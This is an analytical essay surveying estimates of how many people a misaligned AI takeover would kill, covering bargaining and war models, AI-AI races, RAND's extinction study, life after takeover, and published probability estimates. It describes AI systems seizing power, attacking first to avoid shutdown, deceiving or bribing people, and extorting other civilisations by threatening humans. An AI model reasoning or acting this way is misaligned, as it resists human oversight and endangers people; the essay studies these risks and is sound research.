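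Even with perfect information, the two sides might be unable to trust each other. AIs are getting stronger, so a deal that reflects today's balance of power will look bad to the AI later. Suppose the two sides have resources worth 1 to divide in each of the next two decades, and that whoever wins a war now gets what is left of both decades' resources. The AI's chance of winning is 20% now and will be 95% in ten years, and war destroys a fifth of whatever is at stake. By fighting now, humans can expect 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28. If they wait, the AI can expect 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 from a war in the second decade, so the most humans can get is everything in the first decade and 0.24 in the second, or 1.24 in total, which is less than they can expect from fighting now. The AI could promise them more than 0.24, but nothing would make it keep the promise.

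Humans have a reason to attack early, before the AI grows more powerful, just as Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. The AI can predict this and may attack first. Goldstein thinks sudden jumps in the AI's ability are especially dangerous because they leave no time for the two sides to gradually adjust the terms of an agreement.

Humans might also shut the AI down. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) considers an AI that earns one unit of reward per period, discounts reward by 1% per period, and has a 1% chance of being shut down in each period. It can expect about 50 units in total if it cooperates, or 99 units minus whatever it loses in the fight if it seizes control. It attacks unless it would lose more than about 49 units by fighting.

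This model assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If failure meant shutdown and fighting had no other downside, the AI would need a chance of success above about 51% for fighting to be worthwhile. The model also treats disabling an off-switch and exterminating humanity as the same action, so it helps explain why an AI might seize power but not how many people would die.

*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* makes a fair objection to a similar model, by Totschnig, in which AI and humanity could each eliminate the other. <br>

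In that model, each side gets a single turn, to attack or to surrender. The 2026 paper points out that this leaves people no chance to show that they are willing to cooperate. Repeated dealings build trust between equals, but they help less when one side expects to be far stronger by the next round.

Goldstein's argument about how a war would escalate bears most directly on the death toll. In his example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits the war, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should limit the war only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

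Human enemies often limit their wars by observing lines that both sides recognise, such as a coast, the difference between soldiers and civilians, or the refusal to use nuclear weapons. An AI may have no civilians or cities that humans could spare in return for it sparing theirs. Its data centres may be in human cities, where people could not attack them without killing nearby residents. Goldstein suggests creating such lines in advance, for example by giving AIs their own territory in Antarctica or by publishing a list that pairs each human city with a computing cluster.

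All this applies to AIs roughly as powerful as humans. Goldstein says such models are no use for explaining cases like humans stepping on anthills, because the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting. His paper is good evidence that a close contest could kill a great many people. It is much weaker evidence about a superintelligent AI, which could win without a war.

### Wars and races between AIs

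Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. If all the AIs waited a month, they would lose little as a group, but an AI that waited alone might lose most of its share to the others.

Suppose two equally strong AIs are expanding, and one pauses for 30 days to build shelters for people. If their industries double every ten days, the other AI is eight times larger by the end of the pause. If they then divide everything in proportion to their size, the one that paused gets a ninth instead of half. If their industries double only once a year, the one that paused still gets about 48.6% instead of 50%. Even that loss is millions of times more than an AI would accept if it were willing to give up only a billionth of its resources to keep people alive. People could therefore die even if both AIs wanted them to live, because neither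 would pause first.

An agreement to pause together would solve this, and each AI would lose almost nothing. One commenter on Soares's post expected AIs to divide the universe peacefully and leave humanity out of the negotiations. Another noted that European colonisers fought one another constantly and still conquered other peoples. But if the AIs can make and enforce agreements, and each cares slightly about people, they have strong reason to include shelters in the deal. The danger is greatest when they can't make such agreements, perhaps because each is growing too fast for the others to trust it.

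Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI would quickly gain a decisive advantage. Christiano's fear depends on several AIs staying closely matched while they industrialise. In Thompson's model, rivalry between AIs protects people who can move to a less greedy AI, but it would not protect them from AIs fighting over the land they lived on.

AIs that try to take control and fail could also kill many people. Greenblatt points out that failed takeover attempts may come before a successful one, and that a large number of rogue AIs makes it more likely that at least one would benefit from mass death. If each of 20 rogue AIs had an independent 5% chance of benefiting, the chance that at least one would benefit would be 64%. Greenblatt adds that measures against such attacks could save many lives even if they didn't prevent an eventual takeover.

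### How hard it is to kill everyone

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that has long studied nuclear strategy, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, a member of the team, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesized that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change, but not whether it would try.

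They found extinction very hard to achieve, though not impossible:

| Threat | Finding |
| --- | --- |
| Nuclear war | They found no plausible way for it to kill everyone |
| Pathogens | They could not rule out extinction, but isolated communities would be very hard to reach |
| Climate change | Ordinary warming would leave survivors, but a deliberate effort to heat the planet could in principle make it uninhabitable |

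The main obstacle to killing everyone is that people are so numerous and widespread. A disease that killed 99.99% of them would leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. An AI would also need to aim for extinction, control the necessary physical systems, be able to persuade people to help it and conceal what it was doing, and be able to keep running without human support. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the RAND report's conclusion that extinction in these scenarios "would not be a plausible outcome unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome".

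In a struggle for power, an AI in a hurry to win would find it extremely difficult to kill everyone, and would gain little from hunting down remote communities that posed no threat to it. Even a very violent takeover would therefore be more likely to leave survivors than to kill everyone at once.

It is much weaker evidence about an AI that has already won. The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. It gives the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about one in 8,000 of the Dutch population. The same proportion of humanity today would be about a million people. The Rotterdam figure leaves out the soldiers who died in the invasion. After the surrender, the occupiers murdered about 100,000 Dutch Jews, and their control of the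 country made that killing easier.

After a takeover, the AI would no longer have to hide from governments or persuade people to help it, and it could take as long as it liked. It might also cause extinction without intending to, as a by-product of industrial expansion. RAND's finding about intent doesn't cover that possibility, because industrial expansion was not one of the three threats it studied.

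### Why an AI might limit the killing

An AI that took over soon might be unable to survive without people. Its chips need electricity, cooling and repairs, and people provide most of these or maintain the machines that do. RAND researchers concluded that if enough people died, the infrastructure that AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down. An AI that understood this would want to keep alive at least the necessary workers and the people who feed and supply them.

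It is uncertain how long AIs' need for humans would protect anyone. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considers it plausible that AIs will be able to survive and multiply without humans within five to ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debates Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, thinks this might never happen.

Being useful to an AI also protects some people more than others. Mohseni shows that if several identical groups can supply what an AI needs, competition leaves each group with no more than it would get without a deal. An AI could therefore threaten one country while relying on workers in another. People could still deter it if they could do enough damage relative to what it can produce. A strike that would cripple an AI early on might matter little a few years later, when the AI can produce much more.

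Greenblatt mentions that killing fewer people could help an AI keep human allies for a while. Mass killing would make it obvious that the AI was an enemy and could unite governments that might otherwise bargain with it separately. Threats also work better if the people who give in expect to live. An AI might get much of what it wanted by paying people, deceiving them or backing one faction against another, with far fewer deaths than a war would cause.

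The AI would need people most early on, when it would also gain the most from weakening them. Later it might have no use for them, but if it were strong enough, they would be no danger to it either. The most dangerous time for people could be in between, when the AI had enough robots to run its own power plants and factories but humans could still destroy them. If the AI cared only slightly about people, that concern would protect them less the longer this period lasted.

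## What survival without power could amount to

An AI that spared people after a takeover might leave them a comfortable planet, or leave only files on a server. Bales distinguishes three losses people could suffer. Domination means that someone holds illegitimate power over them. Incapacitation means they can no longer build a good life, with food, shelter, friends and something worthwhile to do. Disenfranchisement means humanity has no say in how civilisation develops.

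People can suffer one of these without the others. A dictator's subject may live well despite having no vote and no protection from the dictator's moods. Power over people is also not always domination. A good basketball coach decides how the players train, but does so with their consent and for their benefit.

### How much power each loss requires

Once AIs control armies and economies, they can make people do almost anything. The philosopher Philip Pettit counts such an ability as domination even if nobody uses it. Bales argues that an AI would use it only if it were in a "Goldilocks zone", strong enough to control people but weak enough to benefit from their labour or fear their resistance. The AI would also have to find force more effective than trade. Bales isn't sure the zone exists, because any AI that could control humanity might already have no need to.

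Incapacitation has no such upper limit, because an AI can ruin people's lives just by taking what they need, even if those people are neither useful nor a threat to it. It is likely to do so only if its goals are far-reaching, like those of a trading system designed to keep making more money, rather than one designed to advise on a single trade.

An AI would also need far-reaching goals to disenfranchise humanity, since one with a small job has little use for running civilisation. But it could do so without taking anything people already have. Humanity could keep most of Earth while AIs settled the rest of the Milky Way without consulting anyone.

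Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment require extremely powerful AIs, and that the arguments for expecting such AIs are speculative. His caution matters less if we assume a takeover, because humanity has by definition lost its say once an AI has seized effectively all power. People also live under domination in Pettit's sense, unless the AIs create institutions that really stop AIs from abusing humans, which Bales thinks could happen if some of the AIs respected people. The main question left open is whether people could still build good lives.

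### Lives after a takeover

Humanity is disenfranchised in every outcome in this table. The outcomes differ in how much the AI interferes with people and in what kind of life it leaves them:

| Outcome | Domination | Incapacitation | What would lead to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earth under guard | Constant, perhaps light | Slight | Slight concern, or a reward for leaving people free |
| Shelters on a ruined Earth | Heavy | Severe, at least at first | Slight concern in an AI that is in a hurry |
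| A taxed population | Heavy | Depends on the tax | Trade and taxation |
| Uploads | Total | Anything from none to complete | Very slight concern, or a reward that accepts copies |
| Exhibits | Heavy | Moderate to severe | Sale to aliens, or an interest in humans |
| People altered to suit the AI | Total | Hard to judge | Concern mixed with the AI's other preferences |
| Fates worse than death | Total | Complete | Threats, or concern of the wrong kind |

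Among survivors, people kept under guard on Earth would probably have the best lives. Bales points out that an AI could prevent threats by restricting a few dangerous technologies, much as governments already do, and most people might rarely notice the restrictions. But if the AI had goals for the distant future, it might treat even minor interference as a threat and become much more repressive.

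In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues that people couldn't be free even under a kind AI. He starts from AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Following Pettit, Sparrow holds that a government's power is compatible with freedom only if citizens can challenge its decisions and, in the end, overthrow it, and that nobody could overthrow a superintelligent AI. People would have a strong incentive to please it, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might respond.

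Sparrow is right that people in this position would be dominated. But his argument applies equally to a superintelligent AI that turned out exactly as its developers hoped, and he uses it to argue against building one at all. We can therefore learn little from it about how much worse a takeover would be. Most people would still much rather live under a kind owner than die.

Life in a shelter would be far worse, since the AI would control the air and food as well as the locks, but conditions might improve. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov argues that a superintelligent AI that has decided to keep humans could make their lives as good as their share of matter and energy allows, because planning and running a good home for them would use only a fraction of that share. On this view, the worst conditions would come early, while the AI was in a hurry. Once it had spare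 industrial capacity, it could move people somewhere much better. But it would do so only if it cared how they lived, and an AI that only wanted to avoid killing them might leave them in the shelter.

Thompson's ruler keeps a population because it is useful to tax, but that usefulness would also give an AI a motive to work people hard. Nesov observes that factory-farmed animals suffer as a side effect of being used, whereas a mature superintelligent AI would want nothing from humans and so would have no such reason to mistreat them. People kept alive for trade may therefore have worse lives than people spared out of slight concern. If the AI paid good wages instead of taxing people, some philosophers would say that it wasn't dominating them, because they benefited. Bales disagrees, because the AI would be using its power for its own purposes.

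Uploaded humans would depend on the AI even more, because whoever runs the computer can pause, copy or edit them. They could also have extremely good lives, since a simulated world can offer almost anything. But if the AI left them alone, a few of them might become permanent dictators over the rest.

An AI might keep people as exhibits because it found them interesting or hoped to sell them. One commenter on Nesov's essay suggested that it might also keep them as proof of its trustworthiness, to show to aliens or to whoever might be simulating it. Because an exhibit has to stay recognisable, the AI might feed people well but prevent them from changing much. An AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* similarly holds humanity to the values of the 2020s, however constraining people come to find them.

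The hardest lives to judge are those of people the AI has altered. Pettit proposes an "eyeball test" for domination, which asks whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. The test works only if people have an accurate sense of their own position, and an AI could change that sense so that they felt at ease. It could also make them content with very little. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI that shares every human value except the love of novelty, and so repeats the same "best" day forever. They don't expect this to happen, but the example shows that a life could satisfy nearly every human preference and still be one that few people would choose.

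Some outcomes would be worse than death. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt finds it unclear why anyone would want to harm a powerless group of humans, but suggests threats as one possible reason. If distant civilisations would give up resources to save humans, an AI could also try to extort resources from them by threatening to torture humans. Their willingness to reward mercy could therefore endanger humans, although an AI would have little reason to threaten civilisations known to ignore threats.

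An AI that cared about people carelessly could also be terrible for them. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that satisfies every human preference, including those for spite and revenge, and fills a small world with cruelty. An AI that cared only about keeping bodies alive might refuse to let anyone die, however much they suffered. Greenblatt adds that an AI that picked up odd preferences about humans in training might produce a universe somewhat worse than an empty one, though probably much less bad than one designed to maximize suffering.

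### How much of the loss is death

Spared people could be very rich. If the Sun's output were divided among eight billion people, each would get more than 2,000 times as much power as all of humanity uses today. A billionth of the reachable resources would give each person the light of about 12 suns. An AI that accepted losing a billionth of those resources to delay might not give people another billionth, but even a small part of that would be more than enough for a long and comfortable life.

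For someone who cares mainly about the people now alive, the difference between death and a decent life in captivity is most of what matters. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out what follows if only existing people count. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will die of something. By that standard, a takeover by an AI that cured ageing and treated people well could be better for them than a world where nobody ever built superintelligence. Bostrom treats this standard as one part of a fuller moral view, and says that people also care about things it leaves out, such as living in a world they understand.

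Someone who cares mainly about how the reachable resources are used would see survival without power as almost as bad as extinction. If people keep a billionth of those resources, 99.9999999% of the possible human future is gone, and killing the survivors would destroy only the last billionth. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a "cosmic-scale tragedy" and think confining humanity to a terrarium would waste a universe. Christiano thinks survival is much more likely than they do, but he also says that letting AIs take over would be a serious and irreversible decision, and probably a mistake even if it didn't kill billions of people.

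Many people's values lie somewhere in between. Suppose someone values every doubling of humanity's resources equally. Going from the sunlight that falls on Earth to all the resources humanity could reach takes about 97 doublings. The first 67 provide a billionth of that total, or roughly a galaxy's worth of light. To this person, surviving with that much achieves more than two-thirds of what humanity could have gained, while surviving on Earth alone achieves none of it. How much the AI leaves people therefore matters a great deal, as well as whether they survive.

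Nesov thinks people pay too little attention to permanent disempowerment because they compare it with an ordinary human life. A person who hoped to live for trillions of years and become as capable as the ruling AIs would lose much more. A given amount of matter can support only so much thinking, and a small stock of energy will eventually run out, so a small share of resources limits both how far people can grow and how long they can live.

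He would rather wait, perhaps for 1,000 years, and keep most of the universe. On Ord's figures, that delay would lose one part in 5 million of the reachable resources, which is almost nothing to someone who cares about the long run. But without a way to extend life or revive the dead, everyone alive today would die before the wait ended.

The size of the loss also depends on what the AI would do with its share. *Varieties of doom*, an essay on the outcomes people call "doom", considers an AI species that learned from human culture, resembled humans in temperament and settled the universe. It values that future at 70% of what humans could have achieved, but calls deliberately creating a species that killed humanity an atrocity. If that valuation is right, most of the long-run value would remain after such a takeover, whether or not any humans survived.

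Replying to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, 2025), Barnett argued that a peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view, since few people regret the decline of the aristocracy. The comparison is much weaker for a takeover, which is neither gradual nor by consent. In "Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?", from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they care about other minds too, but don't expect AIs to create a future that is good by that broader standard.

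### How long survival would last

People without power could live well for a century and then die because the AI had changed its mind. Even a small risk of this adds up if it stays the same every year:

| Chance each year of losing protection | Still protected after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After a million years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | Practically 0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 0.005% |
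| 1 in a billion | Practically 100% | Practically 100% | 99.9% |

The risk might well fall over time. If it started at one in 1,000 a year and halved every century, people would have about an 82% chance of keeping their protection indefinitely. There are good reasons to expect a fall, since sparing people uses almost none of the resources of an AI that has already expanded, and the AI has a reason to preserve its own goals, including any concern for humans. Nesov argues that even minimal concern could protect people indefinitely if AIs can keep their own values, and those of the successors they build, from drifting.

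One of his critics called this "a very fragile equilibrium", because an AI that valued people slightly less would let them die out, and one that valued them slightly more would share power. But the range between those outcomes is wide. An AI willing to give up anything from a billionth to a thousandth of its resources could keep people alive and still have at least 99.9% left, so its concern for them could shrink a great deal within that range without anyone dying. The greater danger is that the concern disappears entirely or that the AI finds something it likes better. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that far fewer horses would be left if people could buy artificial ones that were cheaper, more loving and more fun to ride. An AI that enjoyed human company might similarly design companions it liked better.

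AIs' values are more likely to drift where there are many AIs. One scenario in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, a discussion thread on LessWrong, starts with AIs that are happy to work for people and only slightly misaligned. Competition and cultural change gradually alter their values until they decide to stop listening to humans, perhaps within years or decades. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks humans are unlikely to survive for long once AIs control the future and a growing share of its resources. Both describe a gradual loss of power, but people who had already lost power in a takeover would face the same pressures with even less ability to resist.

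Legal rights might not help much. The computer scientist David Duvenaud pointed out in an interview with Robert Wiblin that kings once owned everything and held absolute power, but ended up as figureheads with very little freedom to act. Still, many royal families have lived comfortably as figureheads for generations, so the example is better evidence that people would lose influence than that they would die.

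A threat would protect people more reliably than a title, for as long as it worked. Bales suggests that if humans had destructive enough weapons, and could still fire them after being attacked, even a selfish AI might decide that Earth wasn't worth the risk. The AI would probably have removed such weapons when it took over, and any that remained would matter less as it spread to other stars. But an AI that people could no longer threaten would also have less reason to control them. Bales notes that an AI might disempower humans only while it was in the Goldilocks zone, then leave them alone once they were neither useful nor dangerous, particularly if its goals were modest. If its goals were ambitious, people would still need it to care about them, or to have bound itself and its successors not to take the resources they need to live.

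## Probability estimates and what they change

Several people in this dispute have estimated how many deaths an AI takeover would cause. Greenblatt's 2025 notes for Redwood Research contain the most detailed estimate. He gives his inputs, so readers can check the calculation and change any inputs they doubt.

### Greenblatt's estimate step by step

Greenblatt starts with industrial expansion, which he thinks would kill everyone if the AI had no motive to prevent it. He puts the chance that it has at least a small motive at 85%, whether from slight concern for humans or the hope of a reward from other civilisations. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, so the chance that the AI has one and it is enough is 0.85 × 0.8, or 68%.

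Greenblatt then makes a small adjustment for the possibility, perhaps 30% likely, that the AI has a much stronger motive to spare people and would spend more than a thousandth of its resources on it. That would overcome most of the obstacles, so he lowers the chance of failure from 20% to about 15%, which raises the 68% to 72%. The AI also might not want to industrialise quickly, which slightly improves people's chances. This leaves about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. Greenblatt doesn't explain how he gets this last figure, but it is the same as the chance that the AI has no motive to spare people.

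He adds a 4% chance of extinction because the AI actively wants to kill people or change them beyond recognition, and a 5% chance from the takeover itself. The total is 24%, which he rounds to 25%. The three risks overlap, and treating them as independent gives 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or 22%, but the difference is trivial for guesses this rough.

In the other 75% of takeovers, he expects about 35% of people to die. That adds 26 percentage points to the 25 from extinction, bringing his expected death toll to about half of all people. Most of these extra deaths come from the struggle for power, which he expects to kill about a quarter of humanity on average. In the discussion of his notes for Redwood Research, he said he had been moderately persuaded by the argument that human coups usually kill only a small fraction of a country's people. One commenter objected that coup leaders want a population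 to rule, while an AI might not.

### Which input drives the result

Another commenter shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions but couldn't get above a 10–15% chance that an AI would care even a little. The commenter gave about 1% to preferences from training, 1% to trade with worlds where humans had kept control, and 5–10% to dealings with aliens.

This table shows how changing one input affects Greenblatt's result. It assumes that the three routes to extinction are independent and that everyone dies if the AI has no motive to spare them. It keeps his 35% figure for deaths in takeovers that leave survivors.

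| Change to Greenblatt's inputs | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people killed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22% | 50% |
| Extinction from hostile motives rises from 4% to 8% | 26% | 52% |
| Extinction from the takeover itself rises from 5% to 10% | 27% | 52% |
| Chance of a small motive falls from 85% to 35% | 68% | 79% |
| Chance of a small motive falls to 15% | 86% | 91% |
| Chance of a small motive falls to 10% | 91% | 94% |

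Doubling either of the smaller risks barely changes the estimated chance of extinction, but adopting the commenter's view of motives raises it from one in four to about nine in ten. So Greenblatt and this commenter could agree about everything else and still differ almost as much as optimists and pessimists usually do.

The 35% in the table is Greenblatt's later figure for an AI that cares about humans for their own sake. He put the chance that other civilisations would make it worthwhile to spare people at 75%, provided that the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If these two motives were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or 84%, almost the same as his original 85%. He agreed, however, that they are correlated, since doubts about whether kindness is natural would count against both. If other civilisations offered nothing,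 his estimate of extinction would be about 68%, so his optimism depends heavily on acausal trade, the most speculative argument for survival.

Greenblatt became a bit less optimistic after that discussion. He raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%. It isn't clear whether that 25% covers every cause or only industrial expansion. If it covers only industrial expansion, adding the other two risks brings the total to about 32%.

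The estimate of a 20% chance that a small motive fails could matter just as much if it is badly wrong. Someone who thinks the value of extra stars would usually outweigh a small preference for sparing people might put the chance of failure at 80%. If every such failure led to extinction, the total chance of extinction would be 84%, even with small motives 85% likely. But this is mostly the same disagreement in another form, because Greenblatt counts a motive only if the AI would give up resources for it.

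### Other estimates

Greenblatt guessed differently in 2023. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI that took over would kill more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two in three chance that it would kill everyone. When someone asked why the 50% was so high, he said it felt more like a third that day. He later edited the comment to lower that figure to 20%.

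John-Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt's notes on LessWrong, expects a takeover to kill 89% of people on average. The estimates in this table have different conditions, so they are not all directly comparable:

| Person | Estimate | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano (2023) | About 50% that billions die | An AI takeover |
| Greenblatt (2023, first version) | 50% that over 99% of people die, 33% that everyone does | A takeover by misaligned AI |
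| Greenblatt (2023, revised) | 40% that over half die, 20% that over 99% do | A takeover by misaligned AI |
| Greenblatt (2025) | 25% that everyone dies, about half of people dead in expectation | A takeover by misaligned AI |
| Levin | 89% of people dead in expectation | An AI takeover |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | Extinction nearly certain, with no exact figure | Someone builds superhuman AI |
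| Barnett | About 5% that misaligned AI directly causes extinction | Transformative AI arrives this century, whether or not it takes over |

Levin expects either very few deaths or nearly total extermination. He argues that people would resist if industry began boiling the oceans, and would then either defeat the AI or give it a reason to wipe them out. He compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few crashes are violent enough to kill half the passengers but not the rest. This picture is reasonable for a superintelligent AI, which could easily do far more than it needed to. It fits a weaker AI less well, because wars and plagues have usually killed only part of a population.

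His 89% also depends on what counts as a takeover. Overall, he gives a 29% chance that humanity goes extinct or survives only as a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that AI kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. If only the first two outcomes count as takeovers, and the second kills half of people on average, the expected share killed is (29 + 4)/37, or 89%. If 10 of the 63 percentage points were takeovers that killed almost nobody, the expected share would fall to 33/47, or 70%.

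Barnett's 5% is not necessarily more optimistic than Greenblatt's 25%, because Barnett's is the chance of extinction if transformative AI arrives, while Greenblatt's is the chance if AI takes over. Transformative AI means AI with effects at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. If Barnett thought such AI had a 20% chance of taking over, and extinction came only through takeover, his 5% would imply a 25% chance of extinction given a takeover, the same as Greenblatt's. If he put the chance of takeover at 50%, it would imply 10%.

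Yudkowsky and Soares's condition is also broader than a takeover, but in their case this makes little difference. Anyone nearly certain that superhuman AI would take over and kill everyone must be at least as certain that it would kill everyone once it had taken over.

People often compare estimates without checking these conditions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, lists Yudkowsky's figure of over 95% and Christiano's 46% as estimates of the same risk, though it warns that definitions of "doom" vary. Christiano's 46% was the probability he gave that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, which includes permanent dystopias and disasters unrelated to takeover. In the same set of guesses, he gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance that most humans would die because of one. Together these imply a 50% chance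 that a takeover would kill most humans, which matches his figure in the table.

### Why surveys rarely answer the question

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). In one question, they asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

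This question can't distinguish Yudkowsky's view of a takeover from Christiano's. Suppose two researchers each give takeover a 10% chance, but one thinks it would certainly kill everyone and the other thinks everyone would survive but be disempowered. Both should answer 10%.

Later writers often treat answers to the survey question as estimates of extinction alone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports a mean "extinction risk" of 14.4%, but that figure comes from a version of the question that also included disempowerment. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly reports Ord's 2020 estimate of one in six as the chance of human extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 10 percentage points. Ord was estimating the chance of existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes that people survive.

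Newer surveys have mostly kept the combined wording. The physicist Greg Kestin and Soares used it at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where Soares spoke, and asked attendees to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median answer among 89 attendees rose from the 40–60% range before the event to the 60–80% range after it. The attendees had chosen to come to a talk about AI killing everyone, so their answers are weak evidence of wider opinion. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. One of them put extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of disempowerment.

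A small online poll from December 2025, *quick polls on agi doom*, did separate the two. It asked members of the Effective Altruism Forum what they expected if someone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. The median estimate was 15% for a catastrophe with mass loss of life and 15% for disempowerment without one. Taken at face value, these figures would make mass death about as likely as not if AI took over, which is close to Christiano's view. But only 12 people answered the first question and between five and seven answered the second, so a few different respondents could easily have changed the result. The poll is better evidence of confusion about terms, since about 80% of the 21 people who answered another question did not count disempowerment as doom.

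Forecasts on Metaculus, a prediction website, cover death alone. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, as of March 2026 its users gave a 5% chance that humanity would die out or nearly do so by 2100, with AI contributing about three percentage points. To convert those three points into a chance of extinction given takeover, we would also need to know how likely they thought a takeover was. If they put the chance of a takeover at 12%, the result would be 25%, and if they put it at 4%, the result would be 75%.

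### How much weight the numbers can bear

All of these figures are judgements. No AI has ever taken over, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all (if the worst fears come true)* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10–20% but says that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

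Christiano asks people to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure. He says he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without learning anything new. Greenblatt called his 2025 notes low-effort. A gap of 10 or 20 percentage points between two of these people is therefore not good evidence that they really disagree, though the gap between 25% and near-certainty is good evidence of a real disagreement.

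More facts about current AI may not narrow that gap much. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk from AI, and the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs. The two sides disagreed mainly about what would happen in future and what would cause it, and rarely about present facts. The study covers existential risk in general, but the same seems true of whether a misaligned AI would spare humanity. Greenblatt and Yudkowsky, for example, agree that keeping people alive would take a tiny share of an AI's resources, but disagree about whether the AI would want to do it.

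### Precautions against takeover

One reader of Greenblatt's notes suggested a sensible test for guesses like these, which is whether believing them would change the best strategy. The table below supposes that an AI takeover has a 10% chance of happening and that eight billion people are alive. The last column compares takeover with nuclear war, which Greenblatt guesses would kill less than 25% of people. It uses 25% and counts only deaths:

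| Share of people a takeover kills | Expected deaths | Increase in the risk of nuclear war that cancels out a one-point cut in takeover risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 200 million | 1 percentage point |
| 50% | 400 million | 2 percentage points |
| 90% | 720 million | 3.6 percentage points |

For comparison, a war that killed the same share of humanity as the Second World War would kill about 300 million people today. Almost anyone who would support strong precautions to avoid 720 million expected deaths would also support them to avoid 200 million.

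Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreements about how deadly a takeover would be shouldn't change people's actions much. He says it probably doesn't matter whether someone expects a takeover to kill 25% or 90% of people, or puts its chance of causing extinction at 10% or 90%. Christiano similarly considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%. Both also think losing control of the future would be very bad even if everyone lived, which makes the number of deaths less important to their decisions.

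The respondents to the December 2025 poll would mostly reach the same conclusion. Their median view was that developing AGI becomes unacceptable once the chance of doom reaches 1%, though again very few people answered. With a 10% risk of takeover, Greenblatt's figure gives a 2.5% chance of extinction, and a pessimist who thinks a takeover would be 90% likely to kill everyone gets 9%, so both are above the limit. The disagreement would affect the decision only if the risk of takeover were much lower. At 2%, for example, Greenblatt's figure would give 0.5%, which is below the limit, and the pessimist's would give 1.8%, which is above it.

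### Where the number could change a decision

An estimate of how many people a takeover would kill matters more when a measure reduces one danger but increases another. Suppose a government could threaten military action against a country building a dangerous AI, and that this would lower the chance of takeover by one percentage point but raise the chance of nuclear war by two. If nuclear war would kill 25% of people, the threat would increase expected deaths if a takeover would also kill 25%, leave them unchanged at 50%, and reduce them at 90%.

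The same applies to human tyranny. Putting all advanced AI under one government might make a takeover less likely but help a dictator seize permanent power. If such a dictator killed 5% of people (an invented figure), cutting takeover risk by one percentage point would justify accepting up to 5 extra points of tyranny risk at the low estimate and up to 18 at the high one. Someone who expected an AI to spare people would have much more reason to worry about the dictator.

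The estimate could also affect which deals people should offer to AIs. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of taking over by force. Someone who expects a takeover to kill 25% of people would put their own chance of dying at 5%, while someone who expects it to kill 90% would put it at 18%. If a peace deal removed the threat of force but carried a 10% chance that the AI would later break it and kill everyone, the first person should refuse the deal and the second should accept it, if they cared only about survival. People should offer less in exchange for a promise to spare humanity if the AI would probably have spared them anyway.

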